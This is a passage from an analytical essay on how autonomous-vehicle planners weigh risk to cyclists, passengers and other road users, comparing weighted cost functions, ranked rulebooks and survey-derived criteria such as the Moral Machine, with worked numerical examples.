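The cost function also needs a weight for delay, expressed in the same units as the risks, per second. The next table compares a planner that counts only total risk with one that gives total risk and inequality a weight of 1 each.

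| Option | Total risk only, delay at 0.05 | Equal weights, delay at 0.05 | Equal weights, delay at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 3.50 | **4.17** | 7.17 |
| CLOSE PASS | **3.00** | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| WIDE PASS | 3.43 | 4.77 | **4.87** |

With a delay penalty of 0.05 per second, the total-risk planner passes closely and the planner with equal weights waits. At 0.10, the planner with equal weights crosses the line and passes wide. Its moral weights are unchanged, but the higher penalty leads it to expose the oncoming driver to a risk of 4 millionths. The delay penalty is therefore an ethical parameter, even if it appears in the software as an efficiency setting. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for leaving open whether the car must meet any efficiency standard. Planners that rank their rules strictly can avoid a delay penalty of this kind, because no amount of saved time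 can make up for breaking a higher rule.

A weight of 0.05 per second of delay is very high. Across three people, each second counts as much as 0.15 millionths of the worst possible injury. If that injury counts as a death, at the official American value of $9.4 million, this weight puts the passenger's time at about $5,000 an hour, compared with the official $13.30. At the official rate, both planners would wait. Reviewers can quickly find an unreasonable setting by converting the weights into money like this.

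Some apparently technical choices also change the result. For example, an engineer might set both moral weights to 0.5 so that they add up to 1. The second planner would then pass wide even with a weight of 0.05 on time, because halving the weights on risk has the same effect as doubling the weight on time.

Dividing by the number of road users keeps the terms on the same scale in quiet and busy streets, but it makes the planner less careful in a crowd. Suppose the weight on delay is 0.02. With three people, waiting costs 1.7 and the close pass 3.0, so the total-risk planner waits. If its sensors also detect seven people on the pavement who face no risk, it divides by ten instead of three. Waiting now costs 1.35 and the close pass 0.9, so the car passes close to the cyclist, even though the risk to the cyclist hasn't changed.

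The exponent on the worst harm, γ, can matter more than any of the weights, so equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. Suppose a collision would do harm of 0.6 in the close pass and 0.8 in the wide pass, where it might be head-on. If γ is 20, the worst-harm term is about 37 millionths for the close pass and 11,500 millionths for the wide one, which outweighs all the other terms. If γ is 60, it is almost zero for the close pass and about 1.5 millionths for the wide one. With all three weights at 1 and no chance to wait, the car passes closely when γ is 20 and wide when γ is 60.

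### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. The *selfish* planner counted only the risk to its own car, and the *standard* planner had no risk term. In the preprint, the researchers gave the moral principles equal weights only as an illustration. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Among the 100 highest risks under each planner, the ethical planner put much less risk on cyclists and pedestrians than the selfish one did, while the risk to its own car was similar.

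The dissertation repeats the comparison with weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for inequality and 0.35 for the worst harm, taken from an online survey. It also tests each principle alone. The table shows the harm from all simulated collisions. The figures for people in other vehicles are the harm to all road users outside the car minus the harm to cyclists and pedestrians.

| Planner | Own car | Cyclists and pedestrians | People in other vehicles | Total |
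|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Considering risk at all accounts for most of the improvement over the standard planner, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the total harm. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cuts harm to cyclists and pedestrians by more than half. Harm to people in other vehicles rises by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the self-driving car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the self-driving car.

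The results also weaken the case for combining several principles in a planner. Minimising total risk alone gave the lowest total harm and protected cyclists and pedestrians almost as well as the combination did. Minimising the worst harm, which is meant to help the worst-off, led to more than three times as much harm to cyclists and pedestrians as minimising total risk. This principle ignores probability, so a planner that follows it can accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that is very unlikely.

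These differences may come from only a few crashes, since two or three serious collisions could produce a total harm of 1.5. The gap of 0.08 between the combined and total-risk planners in harm to cyclists and pedestrians therefore means little. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately difficult, and the best entries in a 2023 planning competition on the same platform solved only 36 to 50 per cent of the problems. The simulations are decent evidence that a planner protects cyclists better if it counts their risk, but weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

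Speed is probably not the main obstacle to using such a planner. On one core of a laptop processor, the extra calculations took about 1.6 milliseconds per trajectory, on top of 1.1 for the standard planner. Estimating risk took up nearly all of the extra time, and the moral terms took about 0.1 per cent. But the dissertation reports no tests on a real car. Geisslinger left those for later work with the university's research vehicle.

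### Whether the principles belong together

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

The term for the worst harm is a plausible example of the first problem. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to John Rawls, who wanted a society's basic institutions to benefit its worst-off members as much as possible. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life, but the planner's term is based on the most severe injury that could happen in the next two seconds. The person who might suffer that injury may be well protected and very unlikely to crash.

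The second problem does occur, as several examples in Geisslinger's dissertation show. In one, the planner can either expose one person to a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0 and another to no risk, or expose both to a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. The total-risk principle favours the first option, and the other two principles favour the second. In another example, the equality principle favours certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1 to only one of them.

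Geisslinger argues that such cases are a reason to combine the principles, since each gives absurd answers alone. The dissertation also defends the approach more generally, arguing that philosophers look for theories that are consistent throughout, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and it presents the planner as a first suggestion. In the simulations, the principles usually led to similar paths, but in some scenarios the paths were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

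This is a reasonable defence of combining principles, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. A sum can still produce the absurd results of one of its principles. Suppose the close pass also added a one-in-a-million risk for the oncoming driver, with no other change. The mean would rise from 3.0 to 3.33, but inequality would fall from 5.33 to 4.67. With equal weights, the cost would drop from 8.33 to 8.0, so the planner would prefer this pass even though it is worse for the driver and better for no one, a problem philosophers call *levelling down*.

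Engineers can prevent levelling down by their choice of weights. Raising the lowest of n risks by 1 adds 1/n to the mean and takes 2/n off the inequality term, provided it stays the lowest. Levelling down therefore reduces the total cost only if the inequality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, however many people are involved. A ratio of inequality weight to total-risk weight between a twelfth and a half ranks the wide pass above the close one without rewarding levelling down. The survey weights, with a ratio of about 0.23, fall within that range, but the preprint's equal weights don't.

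Kirchmair and Paulo argue in a 2025 book, reviewed by Hölzer, that the public has to decide whom cars should save, and Geisslinger and colleagues also want a social consensus on the weights. The calculations above suggest that the public would need to see how a car behind a cyclist would behave under each set of weights, because few people could judge this from the numbers alone.

### Risk from the other person's viewpoint

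Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's viewpoint. A car coming out of a cyclist's blind spot may predict exactly where both of them are going, while the cyclist doesn't know the car is there. The planner does use the same probability of collision for the cyclist and the passenger. But its harm formula gives the cyclist a much higher harm, so Tolksdorf and colleagues go too far when they say it accounts for no differences of this kind between road users.

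Their own planner calculates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car. The *egoistic* setting minimises the first, the *altruistic* setting the second, and the *collective* setting their average. The car can't know how uncertain other road users are about it, so the researchers assumed that others expect it to follow its planned path and set their uncertainty to low, moderate or high. They simulated each of their 683 scenarios seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two.

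At one junction, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict its movements. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. This seems considerate, but it gives attentive people less room, much as some planners do with helmeted cyclists. A manufacturer could also make its cars drive more aggressively by assuming that everyone can predict what they will do.

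The collective setting reduced the risk to others by up to 22.3 per cent and raised the risk to the car by at most 8.7 per cent, while hardly slowing the car. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car covered an average of about 52 metres under both the egoistic and the collective setting.

These percentages measure estimated risk, not injuries. A real driver who can't foresee the car's movements may fail to brake, but in the simulation other people's uncertainty affected only their estimated risk, not what they did. The researchers also used a simplified measure of severity that understates differences between the two parties, and they expect a better one to show larger differences in risk. The size and even the direction of the effect on real injuries are therefore uncertain.

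### Accepting risk on the passenger's behalf

If the figures did hold on real roads, the policy would expose passengers to extra risk when they may never have heard of it. A taxi passenger relies on the operator somewhat as a patient relies on a doctor, and we wouldn't want a doctor to put a patient at risk to benefit strangers in the waiting room. Some passengers are children, and others have no other way to travel.

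The comparison with a doctor is misleading because the trip itself endangers strangers. The passenger benefits from the trip and is protected by the car's body, while a nearby cyclist has neither advantage. A selfish planner increases the cyclist's risk to reduce the passenger's a little further, rather than just declining to help the cyclist.

The size of the increase also matters. Suppose a self-driving car exposes its passenger to a fifth of the risk of a human-driven one. Raising that risk by 8.7 per cent would bring it to about 22 per cent of the risk in a human-driven car, so the passenger would still be far safer than with a human driver. An increase of that size seems acceptable if others gain more safety than the passenger loses. But in the Munich simulations, the average risk to the car itself was about 49 per cent higher with the combined principles than with the selfish planner,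 so the added risk to passengers may not always be small.

A regulator could let planners increase the passenger's risk to protect others, but cap that risk well below that of a human-driven car. It could also require operators to tell passengers how the planner weighs other people's safety. It could rule out the altruistic setting, which didn't consistently protect others much better than the collective setting in Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations.

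The planner can often protect other people without adding to the passenger's risk. Waiting behind the cyclist is safer for both the cyclist and the passenger than the close pass, and delays the passenger by only a minute.

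## Ranking the rules by priority

Engineers can keep saved time from outweighing the risk to a cyclist by ranking the planner's rules. The planner then uses a lower rule only to choose between trajectories that do equally well on every higher one.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched two parts of a planner to two traditions in ethics. A cost function weighs outcomes against each other, much as consequentialists judge an act by its results. A hard constraint forbids something whatever the results, which is how deontologists think of a duty.

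Gerdes and Thornton wanted to write the most important duties as constraints rather than as very large penalties. If a collision is penalised a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, the optimisation can become unstable and produce extreme steering. The ratio also implies that one collision is equivalent to a million sharp turns, which the designers never intended.

Hard constraints can conflict. If an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it crosses a double yellow line, the car must either hit the obstacle or cross the line. Each constraint engineers add makes such conflicts more likely.

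Gerdes and Thornton propose treating the duties as soft constraints when the planner can't satisfy them all, with the highest penalties for violating the most important ones. The car therefore follows all its duties when it can and weighs them against each other when they conflict.

One proposed ranking gives top priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, followed by collisions with vehicles and then with anything else. The planner only has to recognise what kind of object is in the way, so it needs no harm model and can't choose to hit a motorcyclist because they are wearing a helmet. Taken literally, however, the ranking would have the car hit an oncoming vehicle head-on to avoid brushing a cyclist.

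Gerdes and Thornton would treat traffic law as a cost, because human drivers already weigh it against other goals, as when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van. In their simulations, a car with hard constraints on the lane boundaries stopped behind an obstacle and could not continue. With soft constraints, it went around the obstacle through the opposite lane or along the shoulder.

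This seems right for the double-parked van, but some traffic laws protect people directly. Waymo's cars broke the law on stopped school buses for a much smaller benefit, getting out of the bus's way. A planner that weighed every traffic law against other goals could make the same mistake.

### How a rulebook orders trajectories

Censi and colleagues avoid the problem of conflicting constraints by leaving hard constraints out of the specification. A *rule* gives each trajectory a number, where 0 means full compliance and a higher number means a worse breach. The planner can then pick the least bad outcome even when every outcome is terrible. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

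A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities. One rule can rank above another, two rules can share a rank, or two rules can be left unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair. The German ethics commission also left these two unranked, and it put people above both.

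The priorities determine how the planner compares trajectories:

> X is at least as good as Y if, for every rule that X breaks more badly than Y, there is a higher rule that Y breaks more badly than X.

For example, a car that crosses a line to avoid a collision violates the line rule more but the collision rule less. The collision rule has higher priority, so crossing is the better trajectory.

If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the rules form a *lexicographic order*. A lower rule matters only when the options tie on every rule above it, just as a dictionary compares the later letters of two words only when the earlier ones match. If all the rules share one rank, engineers can add up the violations with weights, which gives an ordinary cost function.

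### Four paths round an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Longer than a |
| c | No | Yes | No | Longer than b |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

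The rulebook ranks "don't get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance come between these two, and neither has priority over the other. Path a is the worst because it gets blocked, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c or d, because b stays in the lane while c and d leave more clearance.

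Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, for developers to settle. Developers can refine a rulebook in three ways:

- They can rank two unranked rules. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order from best to worst is c, d, b, a. If lane keeping ranks higher, it is b, c, d, a.
- They can merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding them with weights.
- They can add a new rule below all the others.

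Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each manufacturer extend it. Adding a rule higher up, however, may reverse an existing preference.

They also tested both orderings in a planner for a Renault Zoe research car that had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, but when lane keeping ranked first, it stayed in the lane and passed too close. If the stationary vehicle were a cyclist, the first ordering would produce the wide pass and the second the close pass, so a gap in a rulebook that seems minor can leave the main ethical question undecided.

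### Whom the car hits when fault comes first

Another experiment shows how ranking by fault can change whom a car hits. Censi and colleagues gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 34 km/h, and they limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision.

When its only rule was to minimise speed at impact, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two, one for collisions that would be the car's own fault and one for collisions that someone else caused, and gave the first priority. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed than before.

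Avoiding blame isn't an ethical reason in itself. A company prefers collisions that are someone else's fault because it is less likely to have to pay for them, but the person its car hits has no reason to accept that preference.

However, fault can be a proxy for something that does matter. The driver in the opposite lane was following the rules and relying on others to follow them, and the vehicle on the wrong side had created the danger. Kauppinen's view that people who create a danger should bear more of its risk supports the same choice. One way to test a fault-based ranking is to ask whether it would still seem right if nobody could sue the company, and in this experiment it probably would.

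An absolute priority for avoiding fault is harder to defend. Suppose a pedestrian steps out illegally, and the car can either hit the pedestrian (a harm of 0.6, not the car's fault) or swerve and bruise another driver (a harm of 0.01, the car's fault). A planner that puts avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding all others will hit the pedestrian. The Munich planner gives the risk to people who create danger less weight, but never zero.

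A planner could also avoid fault by shifting danger onto others. The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end collision, so a car might brake violently in front of a close follower to avoid a scrape ahead. Engineers could prevent both problems by sorting injuries into a few broad grades of severity and using fault only to choose between injuries of the same grade.

### The cyclist example, ranked

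The cyclist example needs three rules. The line rule counts the seconds the car spends over the solid line, the delay rule counts the seconds the passenger loses, and the gap rule measures how far the car falls short of the required 1.5 metres when passing the cyclist.

| Option | Line | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0 s | 0 m | 60 s |
| CLOSE PASS | 0 s | 0.7 m | 0 s |
| WIDE PASS | 4 s | 0 m | 2 s |

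A planner with a strict ranking takes the rules in turn and at each step keeps only the options that do best:

| Ranking, highest first | Highest rule leaves | Next rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Line, gap, delay | WAIT, CLOSE PASS | WAIT |
| Gap, delay, line | WAIT, WIDE PASS | WIDE PASS |
| Line, delay, gap | WAIT, CLOSE PASS | CLOSE PASS |

The same car with the same sensor data therefore waits, passes wide or passes closely, depending only on the order of the rules. Of the other three rankings, the one that puts gap first, line second and delay third also makes the car wait. The two with delay first make it pass closely.

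People can settle this case without agreeing on a complete ranking. If a rulebook ranks the line and gap rules above the delay rule but not against each other, waiting is better than either pass. Someone who cares most about traffic law and someone who cares most about the cyclist's space can both accept that rulebook. But if the car can't wait, the rulebook doesn't rank one pass above the other, so the developer has to choose.

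None of these rules protects the oncoming driver. If gap ranks first, delay second and line third, adding a rule about the oncoming driver's risk at the bottom changes nothing, because the planner has already chosen the wide pass. The new rule has to rank above delay to make the car wait.

In a lexicographic order, if delay ranks last, no delay can justify even the smallest breach of a higher rule. Suppose the car can pass the cyclist within its lane with a gap of 1.49 metres, and the cyclist rides at 18 km/h for 10 km before the road widens. The car will follow for 33 minutes because the gap would be one centimetre too small, even if its sensors can't measure to the centimetre. If delay ranks above the line rule, the car may spend any amount of time on the wrong side of the road to save a tenth of a second.

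Engineers can soften this by ignoring shortfalls below, say, 5 centimetres. They can also split a rule, so that a rule against delays of more than five minutes ranks above the line rule while ordinary delay stays at the bottom. The car would then cross the line to avoid a delay of more than five minutes, but not to avoid a shorter one. Somebody still has to choose the five-minute threshold, and that choice brings back some of the weighing that a strict ranking avoids.

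### Running a ranked planner in real time

The most direct way to apply a strict ranking is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each rank, using each result as a limit on the next problem. Repeating this ten times a second takes a lot of computing power.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one problem. Its planner rounds each breach to one of a fixed set of levels and combines the levels into one binary number, with the highest-priority rule in the leading digits. The best trajectory is the one with the smallest number. In the paper's example, a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. It chooses a path that returns to the lane over one that gets slightly further without returning. The rounding also matters ethically, because the planner treats breaches at the same level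 as equal.

Torc's research planner from July 2026 uses penalties instead of a strict ranking. Hajieghrary and colleagues sort nine families of rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Rules | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Braking, sideways acceleration, jerk | 100 |
| Efficiency | Distance to other road users | 1 |

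The lowest tier contains the rule on following distance, although that distance also affects who bears the risk of a crash.

The planner squares each breach before multiplying it by the weight, so the gap between tiers is smaller than the ratio of their weights. The safety weight is about 1,000 times the regulatory weight, and 32² is roughly 1,000, so a safety breach gets the same penalty as a regulatory breach about 32 times its size. Driving 1 metre per second over the speed limit therefore gets about the same penalty as intruding 3 centimetres into the safety margin at the road's edge. A large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a small breach in a higher one, which a strict ranking would forbid.

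Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded Waymo data. In every planning cycle, the planner logged how far the car breached each rule, as a share of that rule's threshold. The car breached the route rule in about 17 per cent of steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9 per cent, the collision rule in 2.5 per cent and the speed rule in 1.6 per cent. A breach of the collision rule means that the car entered a 3-metre buffer, not that it hit anything. An investigator could use such a log to see that a car gave up its buffer to stay on its route, which would be very hard to tell from a single total cost.

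To check whether the tiers mattered, the researchers gave all four the same weight. With the tiered weights, compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules had been 0.04 percentage points lower than that of the recorded human drivers. With equal weights it was 0.91 points lower, and with all the weights raised to the highest value it was 1.03 points lower. The order of the tiers therefore seems to help more than the size of the penalties, although the differences are small.

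None of the nine families contains a rule about passing cyclists. The separate program that scored the driving had one, at its highest priority. This rule requires a gap of at least 1.9 metres, and more at higher speeds, so even the wide pass in the example would fail. The planner complied in 98.9 per cent of steps and the recorded human drivers in 99.3 per cent. But the program counts steps with no cyclist nearby as compliant, so these figures are a weak measure of how well either passes cyclists.

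In an August follow-up, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) proved that squared penalties can't exactly reproduce a strict ranking when a higher rule is restricting the car, however large the weights are. For example, suppose each metre of shortfall in the gap lowers the rest of the cost function by 1 unit. If the penalty is *w* × shortfall², the optimal shortfall is 1 ÷ (2*w*) metres, which shrinks as *w* grows but never reaches zero. But if the penalty is *w* × shortfall, the optimal shortfall is exactly zero for any *w* above 1.

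Making each tier's weight much larger than the next tier's was also the wrong approach with these unsquared penalties. In nine of the eleven types of scenario that the researchers could calibrate, the calibrated weights were nearly equal across tiers. But no set of weights matched the ranking for a whole episode, and a set typically stopped matching it by the next planning cycle. The researchers therefore suggest monitoring the weighted planner and switching to the slower, exact method when the two may differ, though their monitor sometimes failed to detect that the weights no longer matched the ranking.

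### Ranking compared with weighting

A ranking such as "gap before delay" is easier to understand than a set of weights, because a weight of 0.05 per second means little without worked examples. Halder and colleagues also point out that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread.

But a ranking can look more transparent than it is. A manufacturer could publish "gap before delay", set the required gap at 0.7 metres and still make the close pass. A regulator would therefore need to see the measures and thresholds as well as the order. The rules may also be hard to read. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret rules written in signal temporal logic.

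Weighting the rules and ranking them both fail in extreme cases, but in different ways. A weighted planner may let a shuttle pass a cyclist closely because 40 passengers are in a hurry. If the rule on passing distance ranks above delay, the shuttle waits behind the cyclist no matter how many people are on board.

A strict ranking fails when its highest rule is never fully satisfied. If that rule is to minimise the risk of injury, the car should never drive, because every trip adds some risk. The rule needs an accepted level of risk, below which the planner can apply the lower rules. Uncertainty makes this harder, because the planner works with probabilities and most trajectories differ slightly in risk. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

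Weights are therefore better for small differences between similar goals, such as comfort and travel time, while a ranking is better where people want to forbid a trade-off. Engineers can combine them by ranking broad groups of rules and using weights within each group. For the cyclist, they could rank keeping a minimum gap above avoiding delay, then use weights to set how much extra room the car leaves.

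Rankings are also easier to debate in public, because people can choose between two rules without any mathematics. For example, they can say whether a car should cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Censi and colleagues report that their cars used about 15 rules, but estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, which is far too many to debate, but the dozen or so priority groups they propose form only about 66.

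People may still want different rankings in different places. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing planners, presents its priorities only as reference baselines because different driving situations need different orders. Avoiding delay might reasonably rank above staying in lane when a van blocks an empty street, but not beside a school. If a regulator published several rankings without saying where each applied, a manufacturer could still choose the one that let its cars pass close to cyclists.

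## Taking the criteria from people's judgments

Whether engineers rank a planner's rules or weight them, someone has to choose the order or the weights. One way is to ask large numbers of people what a car should do, then turn their answers into a rule or train a planner on them. A planner that imitates human drivers also takes its criteria from people, but from their driving rather than their stated opinions.

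### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

Visitors judged dilemmas in sessions of 13. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and it would kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. The researchers varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, of higher or lower social status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

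Because many factors varied at once, the researchers estimated the effect of each by averaging over all the others. The effect of age was 0.49, which means that visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. When one group was young and the other old, they spared the young group roughly three times in four. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course.

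Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mostly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

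Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Planners like the Munich one give less weight to risks faced by people who break traffic rules, and a weight that seems fair in Germany may seem harsh where people routinely cross wherever they can.

The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German and EU bans on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain the decision, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child to spare an adult. They don't argue that governments must follow the public's preference.

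### What the answers are worth

The dilemmas contain no uncertainty. The car always identifies doctors and children correctly, and everyone it hits dies. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

They also accept that their sample may not represent any country's population, because visitors chose to take part. However, the results fit known cultural patterns. For example, people in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but weaker evidence that visitors think like their compatriots, since keen internet users could differ from everyone else in much the same way in every country.

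A popular answer can be wrong however large the sample is. Goodall said in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that the public suggested some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". The format may encourage such answers, because visitors click through pictures without having to give a reason. The British government's deliberative workshops on careful driving avoided this problem.

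The most damaging criticism is that the questions force a choice. A visitor asked whether the car should kill a man or a woman can't answer that sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and the other could also choose to treat both equally.

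The first group gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine, and 87.7 per cent saved women over men. In the second group, 97.9 per cent wanted the car to treat men and women equally. In another study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean people want racist cars.

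Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording. The first two options described killing somebody, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the third option could just as accurately have been described as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would then have chosen it. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

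The reply also included new data from sliders that some visitors to the Moral Machine had seen after their 13 decisions. There was one for each factor, and visitors could set it to the middle if they thought the factor shouldn't count. Among 585,531 visitors, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. For gender, fitness, swerving and whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, the most common setting was the middle. The one clear reversal was on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

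The sliders are a fairer test than the dilemmas, but they are not neutral. Each slider started at a preference estimated from the choices the visitor had just made, which may have nudged people towards repeating those choices.

"Equal treatment" is also too vague to program. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want *impartiality*, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the choice. This rules out some reasons for a choice but doesn't determine what the car should do. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it can impartially stay on course, toss a coin or alternate between the two from one crash to the next.

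They offered 102 people these three rules as the third option in dilemmas about gender, status and age. Participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant choosing at random and 61 per cent when it meant alternating. Support varied far more with the characteristic at stake:

| Third option offered | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
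|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so the exact figures mean little. But a ban on considering gender has overwhelming support however researchers word the question. Support for a ban on considering age seems to fall as the alternative becomes more concrete, so a government that wants to keep that ban will probably need a better argument than public opinion.

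The most popular rule, staying on course, is little help in everyday driving, where there is often no neutral course. Impartiality still requires the engineer to leave a cyclist's age out of the decision, but it doesn't determine how long the car should wait behind the cyclist.

### Asking about risk instead of death

Surveys about small risks are closer to the situations a planner usually handles. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended their German survey on lane position to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most participants considered both the probability and the severity of an accident.

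The answers were very similar across the eight countries, whereas answers to crash dilemmas vary between cultures. Cyclists' answers didn't differ significantly from other people's either. The similarity between countries is encouraging for anyone who wants one standard for many countries, because people may agree on how much room a car should leave a bicycle even if they disagree about whether it should kill a pensioner or a child.

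However, moving a car sideways doesn't delay its passenger, so these answers don't show how much delay people would accept to protect a cyclist. Researchers could ask this directly by showing people the three options in the cyclist example, but they would have to express the risks in a way people can understand. Compared with waiting, a million close passes lead to seven more of the worst possible injuries among cyclists and save passengers about 16,700 hours. For a single pass, that is an added risk of 7 in a million and a saving of one minute. Many people would probably reject the policy when shown the totals but accept it when shown the figures for a single pass, so researchers would need to show both versions and report any difference.

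### From votes to a decision rule

A planner needs a rule that also covers situations that people weren't asked about in surveys. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) built such a rule from 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people.

The first step is to learn a model of each voter. The model gives every feature of an outcome a weight, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that the voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z is:

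P(X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent and a difference of 1 into about 84 per cent. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

The second step averages all the voters' weights into one model, because running a million models before a crash would take too long. The car then chooses the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, when the averaged model stands in for the voters, this outcome is a winner under a wide class of voting rules. The class includes every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

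The result is an ordinary cost function with the sign reversed, except that the weights come from voters instead of engineers.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose three people judge the cyclist example. All of them give each millionth of risk to the cyclist a weight of −1, but one of them cares twice as much about delay:

| | Weight per second of delay | Score of WAIT | Score of CLOSE PASS |
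|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two voters | −0.1 | **−7** | −8 |
| Third voter | −0.2 | −13 | **−8** |
| Average of all three | −0.133 | −9 | **−8** |

Two of the three prefer to wait, but the averaged model makes the close pass, because the third voter's preference is so much stronger.

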